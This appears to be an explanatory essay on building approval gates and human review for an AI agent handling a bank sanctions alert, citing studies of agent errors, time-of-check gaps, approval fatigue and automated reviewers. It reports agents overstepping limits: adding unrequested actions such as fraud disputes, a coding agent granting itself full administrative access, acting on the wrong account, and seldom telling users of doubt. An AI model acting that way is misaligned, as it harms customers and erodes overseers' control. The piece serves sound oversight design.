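The agent should first hold the $2,400 payment for a few hours. The name match is enough to justify a hold, which keeps the money in the bank during the checks and still lets Reyes use his card.

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone knows it may need undoing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with searches that displayed one matching record but reported two. Agents that had held back acted more often when the action was reversible. Of the 12 agents that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. The bank should therefore have the hold tool itself notify Reyes and a compliance officer, and give every hold an expiry time.

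Repeated holds can also amount to a freeze that nobody approved. If the agent holds the rent on Tuesday, an electricity bill on Wednesday and a card payment on Thursday, each hold may be allowed on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links earlier actions to the consequence of the next one. The gate could count the holds on each account and require the same confirmation for a third hold as for a freeze.

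### The right person and the right account

The agent has to establish whether Reyes is the man on the list. Following OFAC's guidance, it compares his full name, birth date, nationality and address with the whole sanctions entry. If Reyes was born in 1984 and the listed man in 1961, the agent can normally clear the alert and release the payment. The rest of the design is for cases where the details match or are missing.

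If the bank has two customers called Daniel Reyes, the agent also has to pick the right account. Zhao and colleagues gave 36 agents instructions such as cancelling a named passenger's flight when two bookings matched the name. The agents acted without asking in 20 percent of runs when the search listed both bookings, 54 percent when it showed one but reported a total of two, and 79 percent when it returned only the first. Three newer models never did so when the search listed or counted the second booking, but did in at least 93 percent of runs when it gave no sign of a second.

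The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 shopping tasks from τ-bench. When the lookup returned only the other customer, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The table averages results over both orders of the two customers, and the simulated users knew their street address.

| What the lookup returned | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
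|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of the street address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the user's street matched | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Agents completed 66.0 percent of the tasks when only one customer matched, so the street check had no noticeable drawback for users who knew their address. The check's two zeros follow from its design, because the agent never received the other customer's account. Hiding part of the address worked less well than the table suggests, because agents read out the remaining part to let the user choose. They named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

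Reyes's bank can avoid the name search by taking the account number from the payment that triggered the alert. If the agent has to search, the lookup should require a birth date as well as a name. An extra instruction to the agent is a poor substitute. When the search hid any second record, the instruction made agents act less often, but the reduction was about the same whether one record matched or two.

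### Asking the record owner

If the birth dates match too, the agent should check OFAC's own list to see whether the entry is still in force, because the copy from the bank's screening supplier may be out of date. If the match still looks strong, the bank should contact OFAC, which can also answer questions about an unclear entry.

Different sources can settle different facts. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that applies this principle when checking an AI coding agent's stored records before the agent acts. The program first has the agent plan again with one record changed or removed, to find which records affect the proposed action. It looks up facts it can observe, such as whether the rules protect part of a codebase from changes, and asks the developer about intentions. It then corrects any wrong records and has the agent make a new plan. If something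 important remains unresolved, the agent stops.

The researchers tested this on 150 cases, 25 of which required the agent to stop.

| What the agent worked with | Cases handled correctly | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| No record | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with approval of each action | 36.0% | 0% |
| Wrong record, with approval based on the agent's reasons | 40.7% | 0% |
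| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Approval prevented unsafe actions, but the agent still lacked the fact it needed, so it left most of the work undone. StateWise outperformed even an agent with the correct record, possibly because its agent got a second chance to plan. StateWise's score fell by 78.7 percentage points without the step that checks whether a record is valid, but by only 2.7 points without the final check on the new plan.

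These were coding tasks with one faulty record each, and a program simulated the developers' answers. A real compliance officer may be slow, unsure or wrong. The comparison still suggests that the bank's software should query OFAC itself instead of advising the agent to. When Peng and colleagues told agents to look at the current situation before acting, the agents did so in only 105 of 150 cases, and 15.3 percent of cases ended with an unsafe action.

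### Authority to freeze

Even if Reyes is the listed man and the entry is current, the agent may not have the authority to freeze his account. Not every sanctions entry requires a bank to block someone's property, and the bank may allow only a compliance officer to order a freeze. The customer's "yes" in τ-bench is also a check of authority. It gives the agent permission to change a booking, even if the agent has found the wrong one.

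*LEANGUARD* (2026) turns permissions into rules that software enforces. Each permission specifies who may act, on what, with which operation, up to what amount and for how long, and the agent's request has to match it exactly. A confirmation can be used only once. In τ²-bench's online shop, the rules also require the agent to read an order's status before changing it. A computer-checked proof shows that every request the software allows has the required permissions and confirmation, but the proof does not cover whether the facts in the database are true.

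Permissions need to be this narrow because agents often do more than they were asked to do. Sierra reports that many models complete the right steps and then add others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where the company's coding agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked it. If an officer authorises a freeze on Reyes's current account until Friday, that approval should not let the agent freeze his savings or freeze the current account again next month.

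The gate should store separate answers for identity, current validity and authority, each with its source and time. If there were only one "confirmed" box, an officer might tick it after checking only the name. A similarly incomplete check led police to stop Denise Green.

### When no answer comes

OFAC may not reply that day. Unlike NCIC's rules, OFAC's guidance sets no deadline for an answer, so the bank has to choose one. If the deadline passes, a search returns nothing, or OFAC says it is looking into the match, the gate should record the match as unconfirmed. The software must not treat any of these as confirming the match, which could freeze an innocent customer's account, or as ruling it out, which could release money to a sanctioned person.

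When the deadline passes, the case should go to a named compliance officer, with the payment still on hold. The officer can ask Reyes for his passport, call OFAC or decide how long the hold can fairly continue. This prevents a failure like the one in Yuma, where border officials released a migrant while a question about the terrorist watchlist was unanswered.

Free-text replies can also be misread. Sikaroudi's software looked for words such as "yes", so it would have accepted "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button or another structured reply. The bank could give the person answering separate fields for the customer, the entry and the permitted action.

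The agent also needs instructions for what to do while it cannot act. The Concordat agent failed 13 of Sikaroudi's Haiku runs that the ordinary agent passed. In 11 of those, it repeatedly refused and then handed the customer to a person. Sikaroudi added instructions for the agent to explain that it needed a clear yes and to ask again. The next test used a different model, so it does not show how much the instructions helped.

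### Changes between the check and the freeze

An agent might confirm a sanctions entry at 10 a.m., and the compliance officer might approve the freeze at 4 p.m. If OFAC removed the entry at 2 p.m., the freeze would be wrong even though both confirmations were sound when given.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study it in agents built on large language models, using 66 realistic tasks. They tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing tools to leave less opportunity for a change between check and use. Together, these measures reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities from 12 to 8 percent. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same weakness in ten browser agents, because a web page can change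 after an agent has planned its next click.

The bank should therefore have the freeze tool reread the entry immediately before acting. If the entry differs from the version the officer approved, the tool should refuse and send the case back. It should also reread the customer's file, since Reyes may have uploaded his passport in the meantime. Claude Code similarly shows its automated reviewer the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

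The bank cannot stop OFAC from changing its list, so an entry could still change in the short gap between the tool's new reading and its action. If the entry is equally likely to change at any moment, cutting that gap from six hours to one second makes a change during it about 21,600 times less likely. The tool must read OFAC's own list, because a supplier's copy could be a day old even if the tool read it a second ago.

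### Recording the outcome

If the passport shows that Reyes is not the listed man, the agent releases the rent and records why. Without that record, next month's rent will trigger the same alert. The record should apply only to this customer and this sanctions entry, and should lapse if the details of either change. Otherwise the bank might miss a genuine match later.

To test how much a lasting correction matters, Peng and colleagues gave agents sequences of four related tasks and, between tasks, cleared everything except the agents' stored records. After StateWise corrected a wrong record during the first task, agents completed 92.7 percent of the later tasks correctly and safely. With the other methods, which left the wrong record in place, agents completed at most 6.2 percent.

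Correcting one record may not be enough. A false alert may already have led the bank to raise Reyes's risk rating, and the higher rating may have led it to refuse him a loan. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose a memory system that follows such links. When new information replaces a record, the system flags the claims that relied on the old version so they can be checked, and keeps that version as history. In a 300-question test, turning off this tracing raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the links between records, which a bank would have to build itself.

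The bank should report any mistake in OFAC's entry to OFAC, and tell the supplier if the supplier's copy is out of date. Otherwise other banks will keep getting the same false alert. The bank should also log the original alert, the answers, any delay and the final outcome. After a few hundred cases, it could measure how often alerts are false and how often a check is right, instead of guessing.

### When a person gives the approval

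A compliance officer's approval is one kind of confirmation, and the officer can be wrong like any other source. If the officer sees only what the agent saw, approval may give the agent authority to act, but it adds no new evidence about Reyes or the sanctions entry.

One danger is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. In an experiment the report describes, 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones if doing so took extra effort. A bank may create the same problem if an officer can approve a freeze with one click but has to write a page to reject it.

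A different problem is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people paying less attention to requests after approving many of them. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests. That rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

A controlled test provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain that drop, but most testers approved the command even early in a session. Sending people fewer requests would solve only part of the problem.

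The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but they still approved 40 to 67 percent of the requests in which an agent went beyond its task. People who had written their own permission rules had the highest approval rate, but those rules also determined which requests they saw, so the study does not show that writing rules made them less careful.

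*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. The bank can send its reviewers fewer actions by letting software clear obvious mismatches. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts with 50 genuine ones, comparing birth years might remove 98 percent of the 950 false alerts, leaving the officer about 69 cases to review. But nearly three quarters of those would be genuine, so the officer could get into the habit of approving them.

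### What the reviewer must see

Many approval screens give people little information on which to base a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that a user who gets a request such as "Allow this action?" with no context is essentially guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what would happen to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

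*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the intended and observed changes and the evidence for the proposed action. For Reyes, the officer's screen should include:

- his details beside the sanctions entry, with differences and missing fields marked
- OFAC's own answer, with the time it arrived
- what the freeze would stop, including the rent due that week
- how to lift the freeze, and how long that would take
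- anything that the agent could not check

The officer should see this evidence before the agent's recommendation because of what Anthropic found in its incident tests. The officer also needs a way to get new facts, such as a telephone number for Reyes or a contact at OFAC. In Peng and colleagues' test, adding the agent's reasons to an approval request raised the share of correct cases only from 36.0 to 40.7 percent.

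People may also pay more attention when the decision is larger. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some probably rejected plans because they wanted a different result, not because they had noticed a danger. The bank could still ask an officer to review the hold, the identity check and the freeze as one plan. The gate would then have to stop the agent if the facts changed before it finished the plan.

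The bank should test whether its reviewers check the agent's proposals carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how often they change or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. It also recommends adding test proposals that contain serious errors, with software that blocks the action if somebody approves one. If officers approve a freeze even when the birth dates are 23 years apart, the agent is in practice making the decision alone.

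### What people still decide

Some systems already leave people only a small part of the decision. When a hot-list alert prepares one of Flock's police drones, for example, the pilot only has to decide whether to launch it. A wrong launch does less harm than a stop at gunpoint, but it can bring officers to the wrong car sooner. The pilot can add information by comparing the photograph with the full record before launch, but can add very little if they see only a location and a launch button.

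In OpenSanctions' trial with two language models, a person decides only if the models disagree. This saves the reviewer from reading easy cases, but if both models make the same mistake, nobody sees it. A bank using this method should also have the reviewer check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making automated review the default in Claude Code, starting with individual and team subscriptions. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. In the test with paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

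Anthropic makes the product and ran the comparison, but the gap between 89 and 13.6 percent is too large to dismiss. It suggests that software may be better at stopping obviously dangerous commands. Sanctions alerts are harder to review, because a freeze on the wrong Daniel Reyes can use the same command as a freeze on the right one. To tell them apart, the reviewer, whether a person or a program, needs Reyes's birth date and OFAC's current entry.
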